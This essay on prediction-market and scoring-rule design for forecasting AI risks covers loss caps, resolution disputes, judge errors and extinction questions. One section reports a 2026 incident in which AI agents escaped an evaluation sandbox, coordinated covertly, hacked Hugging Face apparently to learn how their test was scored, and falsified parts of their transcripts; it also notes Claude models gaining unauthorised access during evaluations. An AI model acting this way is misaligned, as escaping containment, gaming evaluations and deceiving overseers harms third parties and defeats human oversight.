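For AI risk, it is probably better to pay for ideas separately. Manifold offers "bounty questions", where the asker pays for the best answers. A safety institute could pay $50,000 for the most plausible danger missing from its list, and then open a market on it. The proposer would be paid now, whether or not a catastrophe happens. But a judge's opinion would determine the payment, so people would have a reason to propose whatever will impress the judge.

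### Categories and numbers

Fixed categories are the simplest alternative to a growing list. They let the sponsor know its maximum loss in advance and make forecasts easy to compare, but they can prevent experts from reporting what they know. If no category covers power grids, an expert who is worried about them can only raise the probability of "Other", and the sponsor won't learn why.

The length of a list can also affect scores. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus's Baseline score is zero for a forecaster who gives every option the same probability. A forecaster who gave 40% to the cause that occurred would score 34 if the list had four options and 56 if it had eight. Dividing "Other" into five parts would turn four options into eight, raising the score without improving the forecast.

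Questions can avoid missing answers by using numerical ranges. "Under $20 billion", "$20 billion to $100 billion" and "over $100 billion" cover every possible amount of damage, including damage from causes that nobody has imagined. These ranges might be enough for an insurer, but a regulator choosing between safeguards for power grids and for banks would also need to know the cause.

The choice of ranges can still discard information. Gao and colleagues note that Hewlett-Packard divided possible printer sales into about ten ranges for its internal markets, and that traders may know things such ranges can't express. But letting traders bet on any range they like brings back unlimited loss. Gao and colleagues prove that an LMSR for continuous quantities has no cap on the market maker's loss, even if every bet must cover some minimum width, because traders can concentrate their bets on a narrow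 band by buying two wide ranges that overlap only there.

*Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021) presents two market makers for bets on ranges of any precision, and treats a fixed limit on their loss as a basic requirement. One way to meet it is to halve b at each step, as with the linked markets on new dangers. Traders in the first market bet on whether the damage is above or below $100 billion, those in the next bet on which half of that range it falls in, and so on. If each market opens at 50%, the total loss can't exceed b ln 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), or 2b ln 2, however fine the ranges become.

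Manifold's older help page describes a cruder method, in which the market price represents a number's position within a range. On a logarithmic scale from $10 billion to $1 trillion, a price of 50% corresponds to $100 billion. But the price could be 50% because traders all expect $100 billion, or because they think $10 billion and $1 trillion are equally likely. The page also suggests counting anything above the range as its maximum, which for AI risk would lump the worst events together.

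### Forecasts in free text

The sponsor could also provide no list and let experts write their own answers. Chandak and colleagues did this with AI systems. For each question, a model gives one short answer and the probability q that it is correct, and a second model judges whether it matches the true answer. The score is a modified Brier score:

- 2q − q² if the answer is correct;
- −q² if it is wrong.

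Chen and Kash's rule for an expert who recommends one action uses the same formula. Here too, the forecaster does best by naming the most likely answer and honestly stating its probability p, which gives an expected score of p². A logarithmic rule over all possible answers would work badly because it would fine the forecaster an infinite amount whenever the true answer was one they hadn't named.

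Chandak and colleagues derive their score from the ordinary Brier score by assuming that the forecaster gives zero probability to every answer except the one named. They admit in a footnote that this is "technically incorrect", since a forecaster may have several candidates in mind. Suppose one expert gives a cyberattack 30%, an engineered pathogen 25% and a grid error 20%, while another gives a cyberattack 30% and has no idea what else might happen. Both report "cyberattack, 30%" and expect the same score. This is a serious flaw for a sponsor looking for new dangers, because an expert who thinks of one and gives it a 5% chance won't report it if any other outcome seems more likely.

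Chandak and colleagues say that forecasters should ideally report all their guesses, but leave this to future work. The Brier score extends naturally to that case. The forecaster would earn twice the probability given to the true answer, minus the sum of the squares of all stated probabilities. Each extra answer with probability p would add p² to the expected score. A 5% danger would add 0.0025, or $2.50 if one point is worth $1,000, and only if an event occurs. Such a rule would also reward vague answers. "Software failure" at 60% has an expected score of 0.36, while two specific software failures at 30% each have a combined expected score of 0.18. The sponsor would need to specify how precise an answer must be.

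In the researchers' training experiments, a quadratic score did little to encourage unlikely guesses. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. When the researchers added one point for every correct answer, the figure fell to about 4%. The extra point preserves the incentive for honesty, since q = p is still the best report, and it raises the expected reward for a guess with a 5% chance of being correct from 0.0025 to 0.0525. Rewarding only correct answers, with no score for the probability, gave an average Brier score below zero, worse than stating zero confidence every time. A sponsor paying human experts could use the combined reward, but would still learn only each expert's most likely answer.

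The method suits questions with short, definite answers. Chandak and colleagues generated about 50,000 training questions from news articles, and roughly 65% of the answers were names of people or places. The two models used as judges agreed on about 97% of answers, and in manual checks their judgments were accurate at least 95% of the time. Causes of disasters would be harder to match. If a trading program's mistake set off a run on banks, a judge would have to decide whether "financial crash" was close enough to "faulty trading software". Forecasters could explain the difference in longer answers, but Chandak and colleagues left those out because it is unclear how to grade them.

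## Several outcomes true at once, or a disputed outcome

Even a complete list of answers causes trouble if several of them come true together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a sponsor had opened an LMSR market earlier that year on the type of the next serious AI incident, with the answers cyberattack, loss of control, safeguard failure, human misuse and "Other", there would have been a good case for paying out on three of the five.

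### One break-in, three descriptions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and got into Hugging Face's systems partly with stolen credentials.

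OpenAI later let outside researchers study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

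This was a cyberattack. It was also a loss of control, since nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts it at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 5. The safeguards failed too, because the sandbox didn't contain the agents and OpenAI had turned off the filters. California sued OpenAI in November. Its complaint, as quoted in Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, alleges both that the models "launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face" and that OpenAI tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public.

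No court has ruled on the claims, but the three descriptions can all be true at once. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control as separate items, and one incident can be both. The overlap causes no problem in that definition because nobody has to divide a payment between the categories.

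### Why the cap disappears

With b = $100, five answers opening at 20% each and a single winner, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 5, or $160.94. Now suppose the sponsor pays $1 per share on every answer that turns out to be true, and three of them do. Someone who has read the news buys x shares in each of the three, which costs

b ln[(3 exp(x/b) + 2)/5].

For large x, this is almost exactly x − $51.08, but the shares pay 3x. If x is 1,000, the buyer pays $948.92 and collects $3,000, so the sponsor loses $2,051.08. If x is 10,000, the sponsor loses $20,051.08. With k true answers out of N, the loss approaches

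(k − 1)x + b ln(N/k),

which has no limit unless k is 1.

This happens because LMSR prices always add up to $1. If three shares will each pay $1, their prices can't all rise above about 33 cents, however many people buy them, so buyers never have a reason to stop. Abernethy and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of market makers, the loss is unbounded if the shares can pay a combination of amounts outside the range of possible prices.

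Traders can profit without knowing which answers are true. A full set, meaning one share of every answer, costs exactly $1. Because "Other" covers whatever the named answers miss, the set pays at least $1 if an incident occurs, and it pays $3 in a case like Hugging Face. If the sponsor refunds everyone when there is no incident, anyone can buy a million full sets for a chance to win $2 million, risking only the interest on their money. Buying full sets doesn't move the prices, so the sponsor would get no warning from them.

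### Dividing the dollar

One fix is to divide $1 equally among the k true answers, so that a share in any of them pays $1/k. Buying x shares in each true answer still costs about x − b ln(N/k), but those shares now pay only x in total. The sponsor's loss therefore can't exceed b ln(N/k). With five answers and b = 100, that limit is $160.94 if one answer is true, $91.63 if two are and $51.08 if three are. If the answers open at unequal prices, the largest possible loss is b ln(1/p), where p is the lowest opening price, as in a market with one winner.

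If a market splits each dollar equally among the true answers, an answer's price is the share of the dollar that traders expect it to receive, not its probability. A price of 30% for "cyberattack" could mean a 30% chance that a cyberattack is the only true answer, or a 60% chance of a cyberattack that always comes with one other true answer. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) sets two requirements for a market meant to inform its sponsor. Prices should settle at the expected payments given everything the traders know, and the sponsor should be able to calculate the probabilities it wants from those prices. A market that splits the dollar can meet the first requirement but fails the second.

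The price also depends on what else is on the list. If the sponsor had added "theft of credentials", which would have been a fourth true answer, the payment on "cyberattack" would have dropped from 33 cents to 25 cents.

### Asking about each answer

The sponsor could instead run a separate yes-or-no market on each answer. The sponsor can lose at most b ln 2 on a market that opens at 50%, and so at most nb ln 2 on n of them. For five answers and b = $100, that is $346.57. Each price is then an ordinary probability, and the prices can add up to more than 100%.

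That cap depends on the opening prices. Few sponsors would give human misuse and loss of control each a 50% chance of being involved, and if all five markets opened at 10%, the sponsor could lose $1,151.29. The prices can also contradict each other. At least one answer must be true if an incident occurs, so five prices of 5% can't all be right, and someone who bought one share of each for about 25 cents would be sure to get at least $1 back. Abernethy and colleagues show that this guaranteed profit doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss if the opening prices were consistent, because it comes from the traders who created the contradiction.

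Separate markets can't show which answers are likely to be true together. To learn that, the sponsor needs a single LMSR over all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false answers, or 32 combinations for five answers. Chen and colleagues state a bound for equal opening prices, under which the sponsor can lose at most b ln 32. This is the same $346.57, since ln 32 is 5 ln 2. Ruling out the combination in which all five answers are false lowers the maximum loss to $343.40.

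The table shows what each design would reveal about three different beliefs. In the last row, "Other" is true if neither of the two answers is true.

| Belief about "cyberattack" and "loss of control" | Prices, divided dollar | Prices, separate markets | Price of "both", combined market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one is true, each equally likely | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0% |
| Both are true | 50%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 100% |
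| Both or neither, equally likely | 25%, 25% | 50%, 50% | 50% |

The overlap matters to a regulator because if cyberattacks by AI systems nearly always involve a loss of control, better containment would prevent most of them, though it would do little about attacks that people order. For a list this short, the combined market seems the best choice. An expert who cares about only one answer can bet on it at the same cost as in a separate market with the same b and opening probability, and a program can easily track 32 prices. With 30 answers it would have to track over a billion, and the sponsor would face the same computing problems as with linked questions.

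### Choosing a single winner

The sponsor can also keep the original market and its $160.94 cap by having a judge pick one winner. The price of "cyberattack" is then the probability that the judge will pick it.

A rule that the first answer to come true wins favours whatever happens early in a chain of events. OpenAI switched off its filters before the models escaped, and the models escaped before they attacked anyone, so "safeguard failure" would have won. It probably would in most such incidents, because an attack usually follows the failure of something that should have prevented it. An expert who was certain that a cyberattack was coming would therefore have had no reason to buy "cyberattack".

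Choosing the "main cause" leaves more to opinion. California's attorney general called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, which points to safeguard failure. OpenAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), described capable agents that can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That sounds more like loss of control, although OpenAI also mentioned the lack of proper safeguards. Both sides in a lawsuit have reasons to prefer their own account, and a judge in a prediction market would at first have little other evidence.

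Under a fixed ranking, the highest true answer on the list wins, so the judge only has to decide which answers are true. But the price of the third answer then reflects the probability that it is true and the first two are false.

Polymarket had this problem with a question that looked much simpler. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, where officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners but the exchange could mark only one answer as true. The rule kept the payout on a full set of shares at $1, and people who had bet on the other winner received nothing.

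### Forecasting the judge

All of these repairs except choosing a main cause assume that everyone can agree on which answers are true. In practice someone has to decide, and an expert paid according to that decision does best to forecast it.

A sponsor might try to avoid disputes by using a legal definition, for example by asking whether a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 would occur in 2026. The break-in would not have counted under the reading of the law that KQED reported in July. KQED said OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or do catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

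The text leaves some room for argument. Only one of its four definitions of a critical safety incident mentions evaluations. That definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception. METR later found that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. Someone holding "yes" shares could use this to argue for a "yes" resolution. Even an expert who knew every detail of the break-in would have had to guess how the judge would read one clause.

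Judges may also depend on the company for evidence. METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company itself reported those cases. The answer to a question about how many incidents each AI company has had could depend mostly on how carefully each company looks for them.

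### Exchanges as judges

Most exchanges, including Kalshi, settle disputes themselves, so they can act quickly and customers know who is responsible. But exchanges sometimes issue clarifications of the rules while people are trading. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a Polymarket question on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold some the week before. Trading was still open, and a student in London bought thousands of "yes" shares. Polymarket then announced that a sale counted only if it was public by the end of May 31, and he lost $35,000.

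Questions about AI incidents are especially prone to this confusion between when something happens and when people learn of it. In late July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to IST. The earliest dated from April. A judge ruling on July 1 on whether an AI agent had broken into an outside organisation by June 30 would probably have said no, and would have been wrong. The rules should state whether the deadline applies to the event or to news of it, and how long the judge will wait for late discoveries.

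### Token votes

Polymarket leaves disputes to UMA, a service run by the holders of a cryptocurrency token. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the procedure. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the outcome stands. Disputes can go to a vote of token holders, which takes another two to four days.

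Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote by token holders. That share is small for ordinary questions, but for a risk of 1% or less, even a few disputed cases could change what the price means. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) counted 558 disputed events with a total trading volume of $972 million. More than $200 million of that was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, traders argued over whether this was a suit, and the token holders decided it wasn't.

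Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that at least 60% of the voters active over the previous year had links to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. The ten largest accounts usually held more than half the votes. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money.

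Even voters with no bets have a reason to misreport, because UMA fines those who vote with the minority. A voter who thought the jacket was a suit, but expected "no" to win, would have done best to vote "no". This is a form of peer-based payment, so an expert trading on "loss of control" would be forecasting how voters will expect each other to define the term.

*Augur* (2015) describes a token system with a stronger final check. Token holders can challenge a proposed outcome by staking increasing amounts against it. If a challenge reaches 2.5% of the total supply, the token splits into a separate version for each possible outcome, and holders must choose one. The designers expect only the version that matches reality to keep its value, since nobody would trade on a platform that resolves questions wrongly. This could work well for an election result, but if reasonable people disagree about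 whether a sandbox escape counts as loss of control, no version clearly matches reality. Augur allows ambiguous questions to be ruled "invalid", in which case whoever wrote the question forfeits a bond. This gives question writers a reason to be clear.

Careful wording may not be enough to prevent disputes. Wen and colleagues gave AI models the rules of 549 disputed questions and 549 undisputed ones, and the best model identified which were disputed with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes arise mainly from messy events and conflicting reports. When the same models judged 259 disputes with web access, the best one matched the token holders' vote in 89.6% of them. Those votes could be wrong, however, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

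A sponsor with a lot of money at stake should probably name a small panel in advance to settle disputed outcomes, and exclude anyone with a position in the market. The sponsor's loss stays capped even if the panel decides wrongly, as long as the payments follow the rules. But if b is large enough for the market to fund serious research, tens of millions of dollars could depend on how the panel interprets a phrase.

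### Refunds and part payments

Sponsors can also cancel a question that turns out to be unclear and return everyone's money. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). A refund costs the sponsor nothing, but it means experts do best to report the probability of "yes" given that the answer is clear.

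Refunds for disputed outcomes would tend to make estimates of AI risks too low, because unclear cases are mostly ones where something went wrong. Suppose the running question has a 1% chance of a clear "yes", a 2% chance of a dispute and a 97% chance of a clear "no", and AI is to blame in half of the disputed cases. The true risk is 2%. With refunds, the price would settle at 1/98, or 1.02%, because only the clear outcomes would count.

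If the sponsor paid 50 cents on both "yes" and "no" shares in a disputed case, the price would settle at 2%. This matches the true risk only because half the disputed cases were real. More generally, a panel could pay "yes" shares in proportion to the fraction of its members who voted yes, and the price would then be the expected fraction. Part payments don't raise the sponsor's maximum loss. In a market that opens at 1% with b = $100, a 50-cent ruling can cost the sponsor at most $161.45, compared with $460.52 for a full "yes".

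A third option is to list "unclear" as an answer that people can buy. If it opens at 2%, the sponsor can lose up to $391.20 on it. In return, the sponsor can see signs in the price that the question is badly written, in time to write a better one.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

If the sponsor knows how often the judge makes mistakes, it can correct for them. Let f be the chance of a false alarm, in which the judge says yes although the event didn't occur, and m the chance that the judge misses a real event. An expert who believes the event has probability p should expect a "yes" verdict with probability

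v = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

The easiest correction is to run an ordinary market on the verdict and convert its price afterwards:

p = (v − f)/(1 − f − m).

With f at 1% and m at 10%, a price of 2.78% converts to a risk of 2%. A sponsor who starts from a 1% risk would open the market at 1.89% and, under the usual cap on losses, could lose at most $396.86 with b = $100.

But the judge's errors weaken the incentive. An expert who can correct the sponsor's estimate from 1% to 2% expects to earn 39 cents with a perfect judge and only 19 cents with this one. The sponsor can restore the 39 cents by changing the payments instead, which computer scientists call a surrogate scoring rule. If the original rule would pay S(yes) or S(no), the corrected rule pays

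- [(1 − f)S(yes) − mS(no)]/(1 − f − m) after a "yes" verdict;
- [(1 − m)S(no) − fS(yes)]/(1 − f − m) after a "no" verdict.

Averaged over the judge's mistakes, these payments equal S(yes) if the event occurred and S(no) if it didn't, so the expert again does best by reporting p honestly. In the example, the correction raises the payment for "yes" from $69.31 to $77.22 and the charge for "no" from $1.02 to $1.81.

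Under the logarithmic rule, this correction removes the cap on the sponsor's loss, because the payment after a "yes" verdict includes −mS(no), and S(no) falls without limit as the final report approaches 100%. The sponsor must restrict the reports to restore a cap. If it refuses any below 0.01% or above 99.99%, it can lose at most $615.62, compared with $460.52 with a perfect judge and no restriction. The simple method is still more expensive, since a market on the verdict would need a b of about $210 and a reserve of about $830 to make the expert's correction worth the same 39 cents. The quadratic rule stays bounded without any restriction. Its cap rises from $98.01 to $120.26, but its incentives for rare events remain weak.

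Both methods need an accurate figure for f, and for rare risks the result is very sensitive to it. If m is 10% and the verdict market trades at 2%, the implied risk is 1.7% when f is 0.5%, 1.1% when f is 1%, and 0.1% when f is 1.9%. If f is above 2%, the implied risk is negative, so the sponsor can at least see that something is wrong with the assumptions.

Nobody has measured a judge that precisely on questions about AI disasters. Bosse and colleagues had a human expert check 100 verdicts by a system of AI judges and found four errors. Only one was a "yes" that should have been "no". They estimate an overall error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. A sponsor can't tell from a sample this small whether f is 0.5% or 1.9%.

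For a 1% risk, it would make more sense to reduce false alarms than to correct for them. If two judges must both say yes, and their errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1% falls to 0.01%, while the rate of missed events rises from 10% to 19%. Independent errors require judges that are different enough from each other. Bosse and colleagues used three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 to break ties. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, and all five annulments came from Claude.

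## When the outcome comes too late or nobody can be paid

Even a perfect judge would not help with a question about human extinction, because if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to announce the result or be paid.

Suppose a sponsor asks whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100, and pays by the logarithmic rule. An expert who believes the probability is p, and reports r, can collect only if humanity survives. The expected payment is

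(1 − p)[a + b ln(1 − r)].

The expected payment is highest when r is zero, whatever the expert believes. With a = $500 and b = $100, an expert who puts extinction at 50% expects $250 for reporting zero and $215.34 for reporting honestly. Every strictly proper rule has this defect, because each one pays the most after a "no" to someone who reported zero.

Markets fail in the same way. A "yes" share on extinction never pays anyone, so it is worthless even to someone certain that extinction is coming. A "no" share pays $1 in every future where its owner is alive. Ignoring lost interest, even a pessimist should therefore prefer a "no" share to 99 cents in the bank. The price of "yes" would fall towards zero whatever traders believed.

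### Disasters that leave someone to pay

After a lesser catastrophe, money might still buy something. Let s be the value of a payment after the catastrophe, as a fraction of its normal value. The expert now maximises

p × s × (payment for yes) + (1 − p) × (payment for no).

A proper rule treats these two weights as if they were the expert's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The best report is therefore

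ps/(ps + 1 − p).

With p at 10% and s at 0.2, the best report is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. The table gives the best report for other cases. The last column is for someone who needs money more after a catastrophe, such as an expert with savings in AI companies.

| Belief | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0% | 0.20% | 0.50% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 35.7% |
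| 50% | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 83.3% |

A sponsor who knew s could calculate an expert's belief from the report, but few experts could say what their own s is. A report of 2.2% implies a belief of 4.3% if s is 0.5, and 18% if s is 0.1. Paying in lottery tickets doesn't help, because the prize loses value too. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, examine lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, and show that an expert's other stakes in an event can affect the probabilities they report.

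For the running question, s is probably close to 1 for most experts. The problem becomes serious only for much larger catastrophes.

### Waiting until 2100

At an interest rate of 5% a year, $1 in 2100 is worth about 3 cents today. If "yes" and "no" pay on the same date, the delay doesn't change which report is best, but it shrinks the present value of the reward. With b at $12.8 million, the $50,000 reward for discovering that a 1% risk is really 2% would be worth about $1,400 today if it were paid in 2100.

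The sponsor could restore the reward by investing its $59 million reserve and paying out the returns as well. The reserve would grow to about $2 billion by 2100. But an expert who is 40 now would be over 110 by then, so the payment would motivate only experts who care about leaving money to their heirs.

Paying "yes" and "no" on different dates also changes which report earns an expert the most. If an expert expects any catastrophe to happen around 2040, and the sponsor would pay for "yes" as soon as it happened, a dollar for "yes" is worth almost 19 times as much today as a dollar for "no" in 2100. An expert who believes the risk is 1% then does best to report about 16%. Adding interest to the later payment removes this distortion.

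Delay also pushes the market price of a rare risk up towards 50%, because sceptics have the most money tied up and drop out first. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade that found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket in September 2025.

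Few long-running markets have resolved since then, so Maresca tested the policy on simulated markets with AI traders. Moving the resolution date from four days away to two years away increased the pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, but it cut participation from 74.9% of the traders' wealth to 16.9%. Paying interest raised participation to 61.6% and removed about 83% of the added pricing error. But AI traders may be more patient or more rational than people, and two years is a short wait compared with 74. Interest at savings-account rates may also fail to attract traders who would otherwise buy stocks.

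In a prediction market on human extinction, the long wait for a payout raises the price, while traders' inability to collect if extinction happens lowers it. A sponsor who saw a price of 3% couldn't tell how much either effect had changed it.

### Loans repaid on survival

People who disagree about extinction can still bet if the optimist pays first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In return, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). The pessimist can spend the money before the extinction he predicts, and the optimist expects to survive and be repaid.

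This is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Someone who could otherwise borrow at 3% above inflation should accept only if they put the risk of AI ending the world above about 27%. But someone whose bank charges 8% above inflation should accept even if they think there is no such risk.

Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet on similar terms, in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and owes $500 in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a more informative bet, because it ends sooner. The other party gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. The bet began around April 2024, so the interest is about 20% a year above inflation. Accepting makes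 financial sense for someone who can borrow at 3% only if the risk over the bet's term is above about 44%, although Colbourn may also have valued the publicity. The other party put the risk at one in ten million a year.

Such loans can distinguish a belief of 50% from one of 5%, but not 1% from 0.1%. A 1% risk of extinction over 13 years justifies only about 0.08 percentage points of extra interest a year, far less than the usual differences in interest rates between borrowers. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay. A house makes good collateral because the borrower can live in it meanwhile, but the borrowed cash does not, because the borrower needs to be free to spend it.

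A sponsor could build a scoring rule on the same principle by paying the amount due for extinction in advance and settling the difference if humanity survives. With a = $500 and b = $100, an expert who reports 10% gets $269.74 now and another $219.72, plus interest, on survival. An expert who reports 90% gets $489.46 now and owes $219.72, plus interest, on survival. Experts who value the later amount at its full worth do best to report what they believe. But an expert who believes 1%, and treats the later amount as worth 10% less, does best to report 10.9%, so for small risks ordinary impatience would affect the report more than the expert's belief would.

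### Places in a refuge

Hanson proposed a different kind of asset in the blog post *Refuge Markets*. A refuge, perhaps in a mine, would store years of food and power and always house 80 people, including 30 amateurs. A ticket would give its owner one of the amateur places for a stated period. People could trade tickets years in advance, and a ticket would still have value shortly before a disaster, when its owner would need it most.

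The sponsor would also sell tickets to a matching resort. Both kinds of ticket could be made valid only if some event had just happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. The price of a resort ticket would rise with the chance of the event, while the price of a refuge ticket would also rise with the chance of a disaster following it. For AI, the event might be the release of a model above some level of ability.

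In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson lists other things that would move the price of a refuge ticket, including interest rates, general wealth, the supply of places and the risk that the managers would turn ticket holders away. Trading refuge tickets directly for resort tickets would roughly correct for interest rates and wealth, but it wouldn't show how useful the refuge is. If a buyer would pay $1 million to escape certain death, a ticket price of $5,000 could reflect a 1% chance of a disaster in which the refuge saves half its occupants, or a 5% chance of one in which it saves a tenth.

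*Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that the tickets work only for disasters where shelters help, people have time to reach them, and someone still honours the tickets. A pandemic started with the help of AI might meet these conditions. But a hostile AI system capable of killing everyone else could probably also reach a mine with 80 people in it, so the tickets would reveal little about the risk that most worries people like Yudkowsky.

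### Warning events and later experts

Betting on smaller events avoids most of these problems. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* observes that in a market on extinction, someone who overestimates the risk gradually loses money, while someone who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster happens. The post suggests markets on near misses instead, such as accidents in biotechnology or conventional wars between nuclear powers. These happen repeatedly and people survive to collect their winnings, so people lose money for both kinds of mistake. For AI, a natural equivalent would be agents breaking out of a test environment.

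The sponsor still has to estimate how likely the warning event is to lead to catastrophe, and the market doesn't pay anyone for that estimate. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance of a serious AI breakout before 2031, and extinction could happen only after one. The risk of extinction is 1% if 5% of such breakouts would lead to it, but 0.1% if only 0.5% would.

Later experts may understand the danger better, so a sponsor could pay people today for predicting what those experts will conclude. A play-money question on Manifold, which very few people have traded on, will close in 2100, when a panel is supposed to estimate how likely humanity was to survive from January 1, 2024. Knowing that humanity did survive will bias the panel, so the question's author adjusts the panel's estimate to remove the effect of one observed survival, treating it like a single coin toss.

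The correction is too small if the panel knows a lot. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, depending on how hard AI turns out to be to control, so the average risk is 26%. By 2100, a panel may have learned which figure is right and be so confident in its answer that one observation hardly matters. But a panel is more likely to meet if the risk is 2%, because humanity is more likely to survive. An expert paid for predicting the panel's answer should therefore say 18%. The sponsor could correct this by dividing each payment by the panel's estimate of the chance of survival, much as decision markets divide payments by the chance of the chosen action.

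All this still means waiting until 2100. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction system, would instead score distant forecasts in stages, using interim indicators and comparisons with other forecasters. It recommends labelling these scores as provisional, because they aren't the same as checking a forecast against facts.

### Reciprocal scoring

Peer-based payment needs only other experts' reports, so the sponsor can pay within days, while everyone is alive and money has its normal value. It is hard to get experts to report what they believe instead of what they expect others to say.

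Reciprocal scoring tries to reward accuracy by paying carefully chosen experts to predict each other's forecasts. The sponsor divides forecasters with good records into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each forecaster more the closer they come to the other group's median. A forecaster who thinks the others are well informed and trying hard should expect that median to be close to the truth, and so should report their own best estimate.

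In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in two studies. For the first, they recruited 1,479 people through the survey site Prolific in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after checks on attention and consistency. Participants forecast the end-of-month values of ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, stock prices and oil prices. For each, they gave a best estimate and several other percentiles.

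The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would win $100 each. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. The table shows median error scores, scaled so that the control group's average is 0. Lower scores are better.

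| Group | People | Best estimates | Whole ranges | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well on best estimates as prizes for accuracy (p = 0.40) and better than random prizes (p = 0.001). It did somewhat worse than prizes for accuracy on whole ranges (p = 0.03), which matters for AI risk because sponsors often care most about the unlikely end of a range.

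The experiment was also an easier test of the method than an extinction question would be. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the forecasts that participants were trying to match were still tied to those outcomes. On extinction, neither group's forecasts would have that tie.

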